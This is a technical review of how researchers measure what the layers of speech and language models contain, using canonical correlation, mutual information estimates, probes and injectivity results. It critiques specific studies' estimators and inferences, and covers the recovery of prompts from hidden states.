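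Clark, Cevoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions*, provide a second controlled case using Multi-Resolution HuBERT, which processes part of the signal at a coarser time scale and has an additional prediction loss partway up the network. Its word content has an extra peak in the middle layers. The peak remained in a version without the coarser scale but disappeared in a version without the additional loss. Adding a prediction loss at a certain depth evidently changes what the nearby layers contain.

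Pasad's 2025 thesis, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, reports something similar for data2vec, which is trained to predict a combination of the top few layers of a slowly updated copy of itself. The model's content curves have two peaks, one at the lowest layer that contributes to the target and the other near the top.

### Speech models that also learn from images, lips or transcripts

The thesis extends the comparison to models that learn from a second source. Whisper learns to transcribe speech, and its encoder passes its top states to a decoder, as the 2019 machine translation encoder does. Similarity to the input falls and word content rises through every layer of the encoder. There is no reconstruction phase, as the 2019 account predicts for an encoder that doesn't have to reproduce anything.

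VG-HuBERT starts as HuBERT and then learns to match speech with pictures. Its final layers contain drastically less phone content than HuBERT's, but they preserve word content better. To match a spoken caption with a photograph of a dog, the model benefits from keeping the word "dog" but gains little from keeping the individual sounds. AV-HuBERT, which also learns from videos of moving lips, keeps its phone content but has the weakest correlation with grammar and meaning of all the models. Pasad suggests that lip movements reveal so much about the missing sounds that the model can predict them without inferring what the speaker means. This is plausible, but AV-HuBERT also learned from different recordings (TED talks instead of audiobooks), and nobody has varied the video input and the recordings separately.

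FaST-VGS and FaST-VGS+ both learn to match speech with images, but FaST-VGS+ also has to recover masked frames. In the thesis, similarity to the input falls steadily through the layers of FaST-VGS, whereas in FaST-VGS+ it rises again near the top layers.

### Fine-tuning and choosing a layer

The top layers of wav2vec 2.0 may be a poor starting point for transcription if they specialise in restoring masked frames. Pasad and colleagues suspected this because the top layers contained less phone and word information than the middle ones and changed the most in fine-tuning. In 2021 the researchers therefore reset the top layers of the Base model to random values before fine-tuning and compared the result with standard fine-tuning. The table gives word error rates in percent on an easier and a harder test set.

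| Transcribed training speech | Layers reset | Easier test set | Harder test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Top 3 | 49.0 → 44.1 | 56.7 → 51.8 |
| 1 hour | Top 1 | 20.3 → 19.8 | 29.8 → 29.3 |
| 10 hours | Top 1 | 11.3 → 10.9 | 20.6 → 19.4 |

Resetting trained layers reduced the errors every time, which is good evidence that those layers were a poor starting point. The gain is large only with 10 minutes of speech, when the model gets half the words wrong anyway. The researchers chose how many layers to reset by trying several numbers on separate data, not by using the curves. They acknowledge that resetting had already helped BERT, so the scores mainly explained and supported a known technique.

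Choosing a layer is a more demanding test of the scores because they have to rank all the layers. In the 2022 comparison, the researchers froze wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, trained a small model on each layer, and measured how well it recognised phones, transcribed speech or identified what a speaker wanted. The rank correlation between the layers' results and their PWCCA with word labels averaged 0.90 over ten combinations of model and task, where 1 would mean that both put the layers in the same order.

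The usual alternative is to train a weighted sum of all the layers and treat the learned weights as a guide to each layer's usefulness. These weights had an average rank correlation of only 0.66 with performance, even though they are trained on the task and the CCA score is not. A single well-chosen layer often matched or outperformed the weighted sum, and in transcription it reduced errors by 4% to 9% for three of the four models.

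The correlation of 0.90 is high, but each correlation covers only about 12 layers, and most follow a simple rise and fall, so any score that peaks in the same region would also correlate well. For tasks about meaning, the best layer was always among the top three by word score, which is a useful shortlist. For transcription and phone recognition, it was among the top six, which rules out only half the layers in a 12-layer model. Two upper layers of the large wav2vec 2.0 failed to learn transcription at all, despite a fairly high phone score of 0.6.

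Pasad's thesis repeats the analysis with six models and several scores. PWCCA remained the most reliable predictor of performance, especially when comparing layers of different models. The accuracy of a linear probe predicted performance well within a model, but layers from different models could have equally high accuracy and perform very differently. Linear CKA stayed below 0.4 for phones and words in every model, which left little room to distinguish good layers from mediocre ones. The cluster-based information estimate didn't track performance reliably, and Pasad suspects that the clustering distorts it.

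Speed is another reason to prefer PWCCA. On an ordinary processor, one PWCCA run for word identity took 4 seconds, compared with 85 seconds for the linear probe and 129 seconds for the mutual information estimate.

Information can be hard to use even when its PWCCA score is high. The Base versions of wav2vec 2.0 and of WavLM, a relative of HuBERT, have similar PWCCA scores for word identity. But when Pasad averaged the frames of each word and compared the averages directly, WavLM's averages were much better for detecting whether two recordings contained the same word. Aligning the two recordings frame by frame narrowed the gap. CCA learns a projection from labelled examples, so it can find information that a direct comparison misses.

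The thesis also includes a case where similarity scores were a poor guide to which layers to fine-tune. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its weights and training small matrices added to chosen layers. When Pasad added them to every layer of HuBERT, the PWCCA similarity between the original and tuned states stayed above 0.9 up to layer 9 and then dropped sharply, which suggests that only the top layers need the matrices. But in classifying what a speaker is doing (asking a question, for example), the best set of four was layers 1, 7, 11 and 12, which scored 75.7, against 75.5 for all 12 layers and 73.6 for the top two. The 75.7 is the best of 495 combinations, so its lead over the full set isn't meaningful, but layer 1 or 2 also appeared in the best combinations of three or more layers on nearly every attempt. A small change in a low layer can greatly affect the layers above it, and the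 similarity score at the low layer doesn't measure that effect.

### Correlation and information in language models

For language models, "mutual information across layers" now refers to several different quantities. In 2019 it meant the mutual information between one hidden state and one token. *Learning is Forgetting* uses a similar measure. Other researchers measure mutual information between two layers, or between a layer and the label of a classification task. The curves for these quantities can rise or fall for unrelated reasons.

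In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers, and saved the hidden state of the last token before every attention and feed-forward step. For each of the 4,096 positions in the hidden state, which they call units, they computed the correlation and the mutual information between its values at successive steps. The correlations start above 0.8 and rise with depth, while the mutual information falls steeply in the early layers.

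This is odd because, if the values were Gaussian, a rise in correlation from 0.8 to 0.95 would more than double the information, from 0.51 to 1.16 nats. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model replaces complex nonlinear relationships, which correlation misses, with simpler linear ones while spreading information over more dimensions. Their principal component analysis does not fit the idea of more dimensions well, since the later layers need fewer components to explain the same share of the variance.

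The estimator may be causing the fall in mutual information. Fernando and Guitchounts fit a smooth density to the values and then sum p(x,y) log[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] over a set of points. The printed formula omits the area that each point represents. If the code omits it too, and uses a fixed number of points spread over the data, doubling the values at both steps divides every joint density by four. The logarithm stays the same, so the estimate also falls to a quarter, although rescaling cannot change the true information. Fernando and Guitchounts report that activations grow as the estimated information falls. Rescaling every unit to the same variance before estimating would show whether this growth causes the fall. Until someone does this, the falling curve is weak evidence that Llama loses information.

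Even a correct estimate would describe only individual units, and rotating the hidden states would change every unit without changing the information in the whole state.

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the entropy of the whole state in Llama 3.2-1B from 262,144 passages and finds that, at a given position, it is higher in deeper layers. The entropy also grows with the length of the preceding text until it levels off, which happens later in deeper layers. A language model computes each state only from the text so far, so the entropy of any discrete code for the state equals the code's mutual information with that text. Deeper states can therefore contain more information about the whole passage even while the estimated mutual information with the current token falls, as it did in the 2019 language model.

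### Bidirectional and left-to-right models

Voita and colleagues suggested that left-to-right models do worse at understanding tasks because their top states represent neither side of the sentence well. In *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*, Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025) express a similar idea using I(X;Z), the information between the input text X and a layer Z, and I(Z;Y), the information between that layer and the correct label Y for a task, such as whether a review is positive. Because Y is a task label rather than the next or masked token, their curves aren't directly comparable with those from 2019.

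Their method, FlowNIB, builds on the neural estimator MINE. They lightly fine-tuned bidirectional models (such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa) and left-to-right models (such as GPT-2 and MobileLLM) on each task, then trained a small network on every layer to maximise

α · Î(X;Z) + (1 − α) · Î(Z;Y)

where α starts near 1 and falls towards 0. Averaged over layers, both kinds of information were higher in the bidirectional models. These were also more accurate on nine classification tasks. RoBERTa-base, with 125 million parameters, averaged 80.0%, and MobileLLM with 600 million averaged 76.6%.

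Kowsher and colleagues offer a theorem as an explanation. The theorem is that a left-to-right representation combined with a right-to-left one contains at least as much information about the input and the label as the left-to-right one alone. This is certainly true, but RoBERTa and GPT-2 are separate networks with different weights, and RoBERTa's representation is not GPT-2's with a right-to-left one added. The theorem can't be used to determine which of two different networks keeps more information.

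FlowNIB divides each mutual information estimate by the square of the layer's effective dimension, which is (Σλ)² / Σλ² for variances λ along the principal components. For a layer with two uncorrelated coordinates of variance 100 and 1, the effective dimension is 1.02. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 raises the effective dimension to 2 and lowers the normalised score by almost three quarters, even though this rescaling is reversible and loses no information. Differences between models' scores could therefore come partly from how the models distribute their variance.

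The schedule for α also partly determines the result. As α falls, the training stops rewarding information about the input. Kowsher and colleagues report that this information first rises and then drops, and interpret the drop as compression. But their definition of a valid information plane, the plot of I(X;Z) against I(Z;Y), requires this two-phase curve, so the curve can't be evidence that networks compress.

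Their claim that bidirectional models are consistently better doesn't quite fit their results. On six regression tasks, the unidirectional MobileLLM-600M had an average squared error of 0.193, while the bidirectional RoBERTa-base had 0.206 at its best. The comparison also doesn't control for differences in training data, size and objective. Artetxe and colleagues varied attention and prediction target separately, so their work remains the better guide to why bidirectional models do well. FlowNIB has also not been tested on models with billions of parameters, as its creators acknowledge.

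### Which experts the layers choose

In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward block has many alternative versions, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. These choices are already discrete, so researchers can count them without clustering first.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, counted the expert choices of gpt-oss-20b, which picks 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. There are 35,960 possible sets of four, so one layer's choice can carry at most 15.1 bits. The estimated entropies total 206 bits over all layers, or 8.6 bits per layer on average, which means that the router uses some sets far more than others.

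They then estimated the mutual information between the set chosen at one layer and the set chosen for the same token at another. Layers 1 to 7 share a lot of information with each other. Middle layers, particularly around layer 11, share little with early or late ones. Nuriyev and Kulp see this as a sign of distinct routing regimes.

The mutual information here is measured between routing decisions at two layers, without using input tokens, output tokens or full hidden states. Each decision depends on the hidden state at its layer, so by the data-processing inequality the hidden states share at least as much information as the decisions do. High values for layers 1 to 7 therefore imply that their hidden states share a lot of information, but low values around layer 11 don't imply that the hidden states there share little. The router there may respond to different features of a state that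 has hardly changed. A router with very predictable choices would also have low values regardless of what neighbouring routers did, because its choices carry little information.

There are 1.3 billion possible pairs of sets, more than ten times the 100 million tokens that Nuriyev and Kulp ran through the model. The bias in the estimates is probably smaller than these counts imply because most pairs are rare or never occur, but Nuriyev and Kulp sensibly use the estimates only for qualitative comparison.

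### Canonical correlation in large decoder-only models

The central CCA measurement of 2019 was the PWCCA distance between successive layers over the same tokens. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated it in a decoder-only model (the left-to-right kind behind today's chatbots) with a billion parameters or more, so it is unclear whether the uneven changes seen in the six-layer language model recur at that scale.

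Researchers do apply related methods to large language models, but for other comparisons. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) applies SVCCA to the final outputs of different text-embedding models and finds consistently high similarity in their top 64 and 128 components. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) applies it to the weights of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break hidden states into simpler features. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a generalised form of CCA that projects many layers onto one shared representation. This works well for finding what the layers have in common, but it isn't designed to measure how much each one changes.

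For multimodal models, *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) compares a word's final-layer state when the model is given no image with its state when the model is given a blank, noisy or real one. It keeps only the ten largest principal components of each set of states, so it would miss any effect of the image on the smaller ones.

*Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) applies a variant of SVCCA to the representations inside language models, which is closer to the method's original use. It converts each correlation ρ to ½ ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] and adds up the results instead of averaging the correlations. A correlation of 0.9 then counts as 1.47 and one of 0.99 as 2.65, so a few almost perfectly preserved directions can outweigh many moderately preserved ones. Its scores can't be compared with PWCCA distances from 2019.

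Small samples are a recurring weakness in this work. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) uses three numbers per layer to describe how a 24-layer model distributes its attention over the parts of a sentence about cause and effect, then compares sentence forms by SVCCA. English and Chinese sentences in the normal order have a similarity of 0.73, and the model performs equally well on both. For normal and reversed Chinese sentences, similarity is about 0.46, and accuracy drops from 91.2% to 76.5% when the order is reversed. But each comparison has only 24 samples, one per layer. Two unrelated tables with 24 rows and three columns would have an average canonical correlation of about 0.3 by chance. Neighbouring layers are also far from independent, which makes chance agreement even more likely.

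*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) applies CCA to coordinates associated with behaviours such as repetition and sycophancy in several language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and repeats the analysis with the same number of random coordinates as a control. In two of its comparisons, the first canonical correlations for the random coordinates are 0.667 and 0.817, but the averages over all the canonical correlations are only 0.222 and 0.233. Pasad found the same problem with using the first correlation alone in speech models, where the first correlation with phone or word labels is high at every layer and differences between layers appear only when the score includes the remaining correlations.

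## Whether a falling estimate means that information is lost

In the 2019 language model, the cluster-based estimate of information about the current token falls from layer to layer. Voita and colleagues take this as evidence that the model discards information about its input. Sceptics argue that the true mutual information may not have changed. They first made this argument about small classifiers, and a theorem from 2025 extends it to left-to-right language models.

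### The dispute over binned estimates

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), whose experiment inspired the 2019 curves, followed a small network through training instead of comparing its layers at the end. The network had tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, and learned to sort 4,096 inputs into two classes. They divided each unit's range into 30 bins. The estimated information about the correct class rose quickly early in training, and then the estimated information about the input slowly fell. They called this fall compression, attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, and credited it with the network's success on new examples.

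*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviews the dispute that followed. In 2018, Saxe and colleagues found the same compression when they trained on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness. They also found it in a badly overfitted tanh network, so compression doesn't guarantee success on new examples. They found no compression with ReLU units, whose outputs have no upper limit.

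The difference comes from how the outputs fall into bins. As the weights of a tanh network grow, its outputs cluster near −1 and 1, so more inputs share a bin and the estimate falls. ReLU outputs spread out as the weights grow, so they occupy more bins and the estimate rises.

Later studies didn't settle the matter. Of the 20 entries in Geiger's overview, 6 report compression, 5 report none, and 9 have mixed results. Many of these studies used different estimators, and Geiger argues that their plots can't contradict one another because they show different quantities under the same axis labels.

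### Constant information in a deterministic network

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) raised a more basic objection in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. A deterministic network always computes the same hidden vector from the same input. If different inputs produce different vectors, the vector identifies the input, and the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the input. For the 4,096 inputs in the 2017 work, that is ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats, at every layer throughout training. For continuous inputs, the mutual information is infinite.

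With strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh, different inputs produce different vectors for practically any choice of weights, even if the layers get narrower. A network can store details of its input in arbitrarily small variations of its outputs. The compression in the 2017 plots therefore can't have been a fall in true mutual information.

Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed the 2017 curves with several bin sizes. With large bins, the estimates rose and fell during training. As the bins shrank, the curves approached a flat line at 8.3 nats. This is convincing because the 4,096 inputs are the entire distribution, so there is none of the finite-sample bias that usually makes small bins unreliable.

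Goldfeld and colleagues then found that estimates made with large bins had measured clustering. In a deterministic network, the binned estimate is the entropy of the bin labels, which is high when the vectors spread over many bins and low when they gather in a few.

They added a little Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit, during both training and use, to make the information itself meaningful. The noise makes nearby vectors hard to tell apart, so information about the input can actually be lost.

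Their smallest example is a single tanh unit with four possible inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, that has to separate 3 from the rest. Without noise, any nonzero weight gives each input a different output, so the output carries 2 bits of information about the input if the inputs are equally likely. With noise, the information first rises as the four outputs move apart, then falls in two steps as the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 merge near the lower limit of tanh. Once the noise hides the differences among those three, the information is 0.81 bits.

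The same thing happened in a noisy version of the 2017 network, where the information fell as inputs from the same class clustered together. When Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to rotations, the clusters and the fall both disappeared, and accuracy on new examples was 98% instead of 97%. With or without the penalty, the entropy of the bin labels rose and fell with the information. The binned curves of 2017 therefore tracked a real property of the layer, its geometry.

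Adding noise is a good remedy in small networks. In a digit classifier, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 left the number of errors almost unchanged (51 instead of 50), though a standard deviation of 0.5 raised it to about 2,200. But the number of samples that any good estimator needs grows exponentially with the width of the layer, which makes the method impractical for a layer of 512 dimensions. Even for the 2017 network, whose hidden layers have at most ten units, the error guarantee required 4 billion samples. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

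In his thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Shwartz-Ziv (2021) accepts that information in deterministic networks is hard to measure. He instead studies infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, for which many information quantities can be computed. According to Geiger, the experiments on these networks showed no compression during training.

### From bins to clusters

Geiger argues that most other estimators also respond to geometry, including those that use added noise, kernels or distances to nearest neighbours. He says the estimate can fall either because the whole cloud of vectors shrinks relative to the bins or because the vectors gather in a few dense groups. K-means has no fixed bin size, so shrinking every distance by the same factor leaves its clusters unchanged. Uniform shrinking therefore can't lower the 2019 curves, but changes in the relative distances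 between states can, as in the earlier "cat" and "dog" example.

Geiger also notes that estimates can violate the data-processing inequality, even for whole layers. In one small network, the estimated information about the input rose from a two-unit layer to the 12-unit layer above it, because the wider layer had more bins to fill. The true information can't rise from one layer to the next.

This weakens the 2019 argument's inference that information returning near the top of the masked model must come from other tokens. The inference holds for true mutual information, but the estimate can also rise because a feed-forward block moves states for different words further apart. The test with randomly replaced tokens avoids this problem because the state starts with no information about the correct word beyond what its position provides, so any information it gains must come from the context.

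Kornblith and colleagues conclude that mutual information is "not useful" for comparing representations. This conclusion applies to the true mutual information. The estimates vary between layers, but they measure something else.

### Hidden states that identify their prompt

The argument so far concerns the information between a whole input and a whole layer, whereas the 2019 curves concern one token and the state at one position. That state also depends on other words, so two sentences with different words at that position could in principle produce the same state. If this happened often, the true information about the token would fall.

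Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in a decoder-only Transformer with randomly initialised weights, two different prompts have different last-token hidden states with probability one. This remains true after any finite number of training steps. The map from prompts to these states is therefore injective, so no information about the prompt is lost.

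The proof has four steps:

1. Fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
2. Find one setting of the weights at which the distance isn't zero. If the prompts end in different tokens, switch off every layer, so that the state is just the embedding plus the position vector. If they differ earlier, set one attention head to copy the differing token to the last position.
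3. The distance is therefore not zero everywhere, and random initialisation will hit the exceptional set with probability zero. The number of possible prompts up to a given length is finite, so this holds for all pairs at once.
4. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. Training therefore doesn't lead into the exceptional set either.

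The result contradicts the common intuition that a Transformer must lose information because normalisation and attention can each map different inputs to the same output. They can do so when the inputs are arbitrary vectors, but prompts make up only a finite set of starting points. In the earlier coin-flip example, one layer erased a token from its position by cancelling it exactly. The theorem implies that trained weights almost never produce such an exact cancellation.

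### What this implies for the 2019 curves

If a state identifies its whole prompt, it identifies the prompt's last token, T. No uncertainty about T remains once the state h is known, so

I(T;h) = H(T) − H(T|h) = H(T) − 0 = H(T)

The right-hand side is the entropy of the tokens in the text, which does not depend on the layer. In a left-to-right model, the state at any position depends only on the text up to that point, so every position is the last token of some prompt. If the theorem applies, the true information about the current token is constant with depth, and the falling curve of the 2019 language model must reflect something other than a loss of information.

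The rising curve for the next token has the same problem. From the first layer onwards, the state identifies all of the text so far, so it contains as much information about the next token as the text does. Only the step from the embedding to the first layer can add any. The two processes that Voita and colleagues describe, losing information about the input and accumulating information about the output, would then both be changes in how the states are arranged.

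### Which models the theorem covers

The 2019 curves cover every layer, and the theorem applies to every layer too, because the first four layers of a six-layer model, for example, are themselves a Transformer. Other details of the 2019 models fit the theorem less well.

The proof requires activation functions to be analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 current language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, and all of them meet this requirement. Voita and colleagues followed the 2017 Transformer design, which uses ReLU. ReLU isn't analytic because it has a corner at zero, and it maps both −1 and −2 to zero. In a Transformer, the block adds that output to a vector that still differs between the two cases, so a collision would again require an exact cancellation. The conclusion probably still holds with ReLU, but the published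 proof doesn't establish it. The 2017 design also normalises at a different point from the models in the proof and is trained with Adam, whereas the theorem is about ordinary gradient descent.

The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues does not cover masked models and translation encoders, which attend in both directions. For the identity of the current token, the first half of the argument seems to carry over. If two sentences have different words at the measured position and every layer is switched off, the two states are just different embeddings plus position vectors, so collisions are confined to a set without volume. The half about training would need a new proof for each objective. Without one, the mild fall in the translation encoder and the dip in the masked model could still include changes in true information.

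Finally, the theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. A state of 512 numbers with 32 bits each has 16,384 bits. Specifying an arbitrary sequence of 1,100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 16,460 bits, so some prompts of that length must share a state. Injectivity on a real machine therefore has to be tested empirically. The limit matters little for the current token, whose identity takes only 15 bits to specify.

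### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs per model. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than one millionth apart, and found none at any layer they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last. They also added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, and found no collisions among the resulting pairs, more than 343 billion per model.

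In a test directly relevant to the information bottleneck, Nikolaou and colleagues ended 10,000 different 50-token passages with the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy animal. The next word is "dog" whatever the passage is about, so an ideal bottleneck would discard the passage. In all three models tested, every pair of final states remained distinct.

Another experiment, on GPT-2 Small, an older language model with 12 layers, resembles the 2019 setup but holds the context fixed. Nikolaou and colleagues added 1,000 different tokens, one at a time, to each of 100 prompts and measured the smallest distance between the resulting states. On average, this distance grew from 1.85 at the first layer to 4.64 at the last. Different current tokens therefore moved further apart with depth when the context was fixed, while in the 2019 language model, clusters drawn from many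 contexts matched the tokens less and less. Both results can be true if context moves the states for a given word further apart than it moves the states for different words in one sentence.

Hidden states often get longer with depth, and the distances between them grow accordingly, so a distance of 4.64 at the last layer may not separate them any better than 1.85 at the first. Nikolaou and colleagues also rounded the weights of several models to four or eight bits and found no collisions, but this doesn't show whether rounding the states would cause them.

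### Recovering text from hidden states

Injectivity implies that someone could in principle recover a prompt from its hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that does this one token at a time. To find the first token, it runs candidates through the model until one of them reproduces the recorded state at position 1. It then keeps that token and tries candidates for position 2, and so on. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. In the worst case, it tries the whole vocabulary at every position.

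On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. With Llama 3.1 8B rounded to four bits, SIPIT again made no errors and tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower method that makes errors easier to examine. It adjusts an artificial embedding until the model's output matches the recorded state, then tests the real tokens nearest to that embedding. With up to 2,000 candidates per position, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. With up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many adjustment steps, it recovered 97.5%. When both methods were run on the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and was at least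 27 times as fast.

Most of the failures involved frequent function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. A wider search fixed nearly all of these failures, so the states had still contained the words. The method can also detect mistakes, because a correct token reproduces the recorded state almost perfectly, while a wrong one leaves a mismatch that grows to about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of the prompt.

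This is strong evidence that the last layer of GPT-2 doesn't lose its input. But unlike k-means, both methods use the model's own weights and the states at every position, and they recover each token with the preceding text already given. Their success shows that the state and the earlier words together determine the current token. The 2019 curves concern the state alone, with the earlier words unknown. The theorem covers that case as well, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient way to recover a prompt from a single state.

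### Information that a decoder can use

The reply to the sceptics starts from this gap. The later layers of a model apply a few fixed operations to a state rather than searching through a vocabulary to work out what it contains. Information that is too hard to extract with those operations is effectively missing for those layers.

In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) froze a small Transformer language model and trained a second network to reconstruct 512 tokens of text from the last token's final state. The second network got 5.0% of the tokens right, barely more than the 4.7% from an untrained model. It got 33.5% right when the frozen model was instead an autoencoder, trained to reproduce its input. Badger accepts that different inputs almost certainly have different states, but argues that a model is invertible in a useful sense only if someone can find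 the inverse with a reasonable amount of computation.

His test is much harder than identifying the current token. The state has 512 numbers, so each would have to encode, on average, the identity of one token, which takes up to 13 bits with his vocabulary of about 8,000. The result shows that a state can identify a prompt even when a trained decoder recovers almost none of it, but it doesn't show that the current token is hard to read.

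Xu and colleagues turned this idea into a definition in 2020. Choose a family V of decoders, such as all linear ones. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average log loss that a decoder in V can reach when it predicts Y without seeing anything, and H_V(Y|L) the lowest when it sees the layer L. The usable information is

I_V(L→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|L)

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible decoder, but it can be much lower if V is restricted. For example, a message encrypted with a public key completely determines the original text, but its usable information about that text is close to zero for any practical decoder.

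Usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, because processing can make information easier to extract. Decrypting a message, for example, raises its usable information from nearly zero to the full amount. Usable information can therefore fall and rise again with depth, even when it is measured over an entire layer and the true mutual information never changes.

Apart from finite-sample bias, the 2019 estimate equals the usable information for a decoder that sees only which of the 10,000 clusters a state belongs to. The falling curve shows that this decoder gets worse at identifying the current token, which is a real change in the model that the injectivity theorem doesn't rule out.

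Whether the change matters to the model depends on how closely that decoder resembles the next layer. An attention head computes its queries, keys and values with linear maps, and a feed-forward block also begins with one, so a linear decoder is a better stand-in for the next layer than a cluster label. Each method can recover information that the other misses. In the "cat" and "dog" example, where only a weak coordinate identified the word, two clusters recovered almost nothing, but a linear decoder would recover the full 1 bit. If the states for "cat" instead lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for "dog" near (1, −1) and (−1, 1), four clusters recover the full 1 bit and a linear decoder recovers nothing.

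There is some evidence that training makes word identity harder to read from a network's states. Voita and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman in which probes identified words better from untrained recurrent networks than from trained ones. An untrained network has learned nothing about language, but it also hasn't rearranged its states to make predictions.

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), by contrast, treat a probe as a way of estimating true mutual information, so the best probe is the one with the lowest loss, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound on that information. They also note that, by the data-processing inequality, a model's representations can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence itself, and that they contain exactly as much if the map from sentences to representations is injective.

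Both positions are consistent, but they concern different questions. Pimentel and colleagues' approach is right for testing whether a layer still contains a word, but in a left-to-right model the layer almost always does, so the approach is poor for comparing layers. Usable information can distinguish layers, but the result depends on the chosen decoders. A claim such as "layer 5 has lost the current token" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which decoder can no longer recover the token.

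### Telling loss, weaker clustering and movement apart

A curve can fall for three reasons. First, information may be lost because states for different tokens become indistinguishable at the precision the network works with. Second, the states may cluster less by token, so that they remain distinguishable but states close to each other no longer tend to share a token. Third, attention may move the content to other positions while the original position keeps less of it, which Pasad and colleagues call "de-localization".

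Attention copies content to other positions without removing it from the original one, so copying explains a falling estimate only if the content also becomes harder to read at the original position. In a left-to-right model, attention can copy content only to later positions.

An experiment could separate the causes. Take ordinary sentences and replace one token in each with a random choice from 1,000 equally likely ones. The surrounding words then give no clue to the token, and its entropy is known to be 6.9 nats. At every layer, train probes to name the token from the state at its own position, and train others to name it from the states elsewhere in the sentence. Run the cluster-based estimate on the same states. Where the cluster-based estimate falls, the three causes predict different results:

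| Cause of the fall | Probe at the token's own position | Probes at other positions |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Gets worse | Do not improve |
| Weaker clustering | Stays accurate | No particular change |
| Movement | Gets worse | Improve |

The probes should include linear ones and much larger nonlinear ones. If only the linear probes get worse, the token is still there but in a form that the next layer can't read directly. If even the largest probe fails, the token may be gone or the probe may be too weak, as Badger's result illustrates. SIPIT could help distinguish these two cases, since it finds the token whenever the state and the earlier words together determine it.

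Because exact collisions almost never occur, the probes should also read states with a little noise added, in the spirit of Goldfeld and colleagues. The noise should be as large as the model tolerates without changing its predictions. If that much noise hides the token's identity, the rest of the model can't depend on the fine detail that carried it, and "lost" is a fair description. The random tokens are a weakness of this design because ordinary language models, unlike masked models, aren't trained on them and may process them unusually. The experiment would therefore need a second run on unaltered text, with probes given only the context as a baseline.

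Weaker clustering most likely explains the falling estimate in the 2019 language model. The theorem comes close to ruling out an exact loss, and the nearest-neighbour test, whose score fell along with the information estimate, also depends on distances between representations. But Voita and colleagues didn't train probes to identify the current token, so we don't know how much of its identity a linear map could still have recovered at the top layer.

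## Whether a correlation distance measures how much a layer does

Voita and colleagues used the PWCCA distance between the hidden states before and after a layer to study "how much processing is happening in a given layer". On this reading, the larger the distance, the more the layer has done. Two short calculations show that the distance can be large for a layer that does little and small for one that does a lot.

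### Reshaping without distance, and distance without content

In the earlier "cat" and "dog" example, the first coordinate is +1 or −1 and identifies the word, while the second varies with the context and has a standard deviation of 10. If a layer multiplies the first coordinate by 100, the mixed states separate into one group for each word. But this multiplication is an invertible linear map, so the PWCCA distance is 0.

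A trained Transformer's weights are fixed, so the next layer cannot adjust to undo the map, as the usual defence assumes it can. The map reduces the context coordinate's share of the state's squared length from 99% to 1%. Because the model then normalises the state's length, the layers above receive a much weaker context signal.

The other problem comes from the running sum. Take one direction in which the state has a variance of 1, and let the layer add an update of variance v that is uncorrelated with the state. The correlation between the old and new states is then

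ρ = 1 / √(1 + v)

An update of variance 0.1 gives a correlation of 0.95, and one of variance 1 gives 0.71. If all directions behave the same way, the PWCCA distances are 0.05 and 0.29. The formula doesn't depend on what the update contains, so random noise with a variance of 1 produces the same distance as an update of the same variance that distinguishes "bank" as a riverside from "bank" as a lender.

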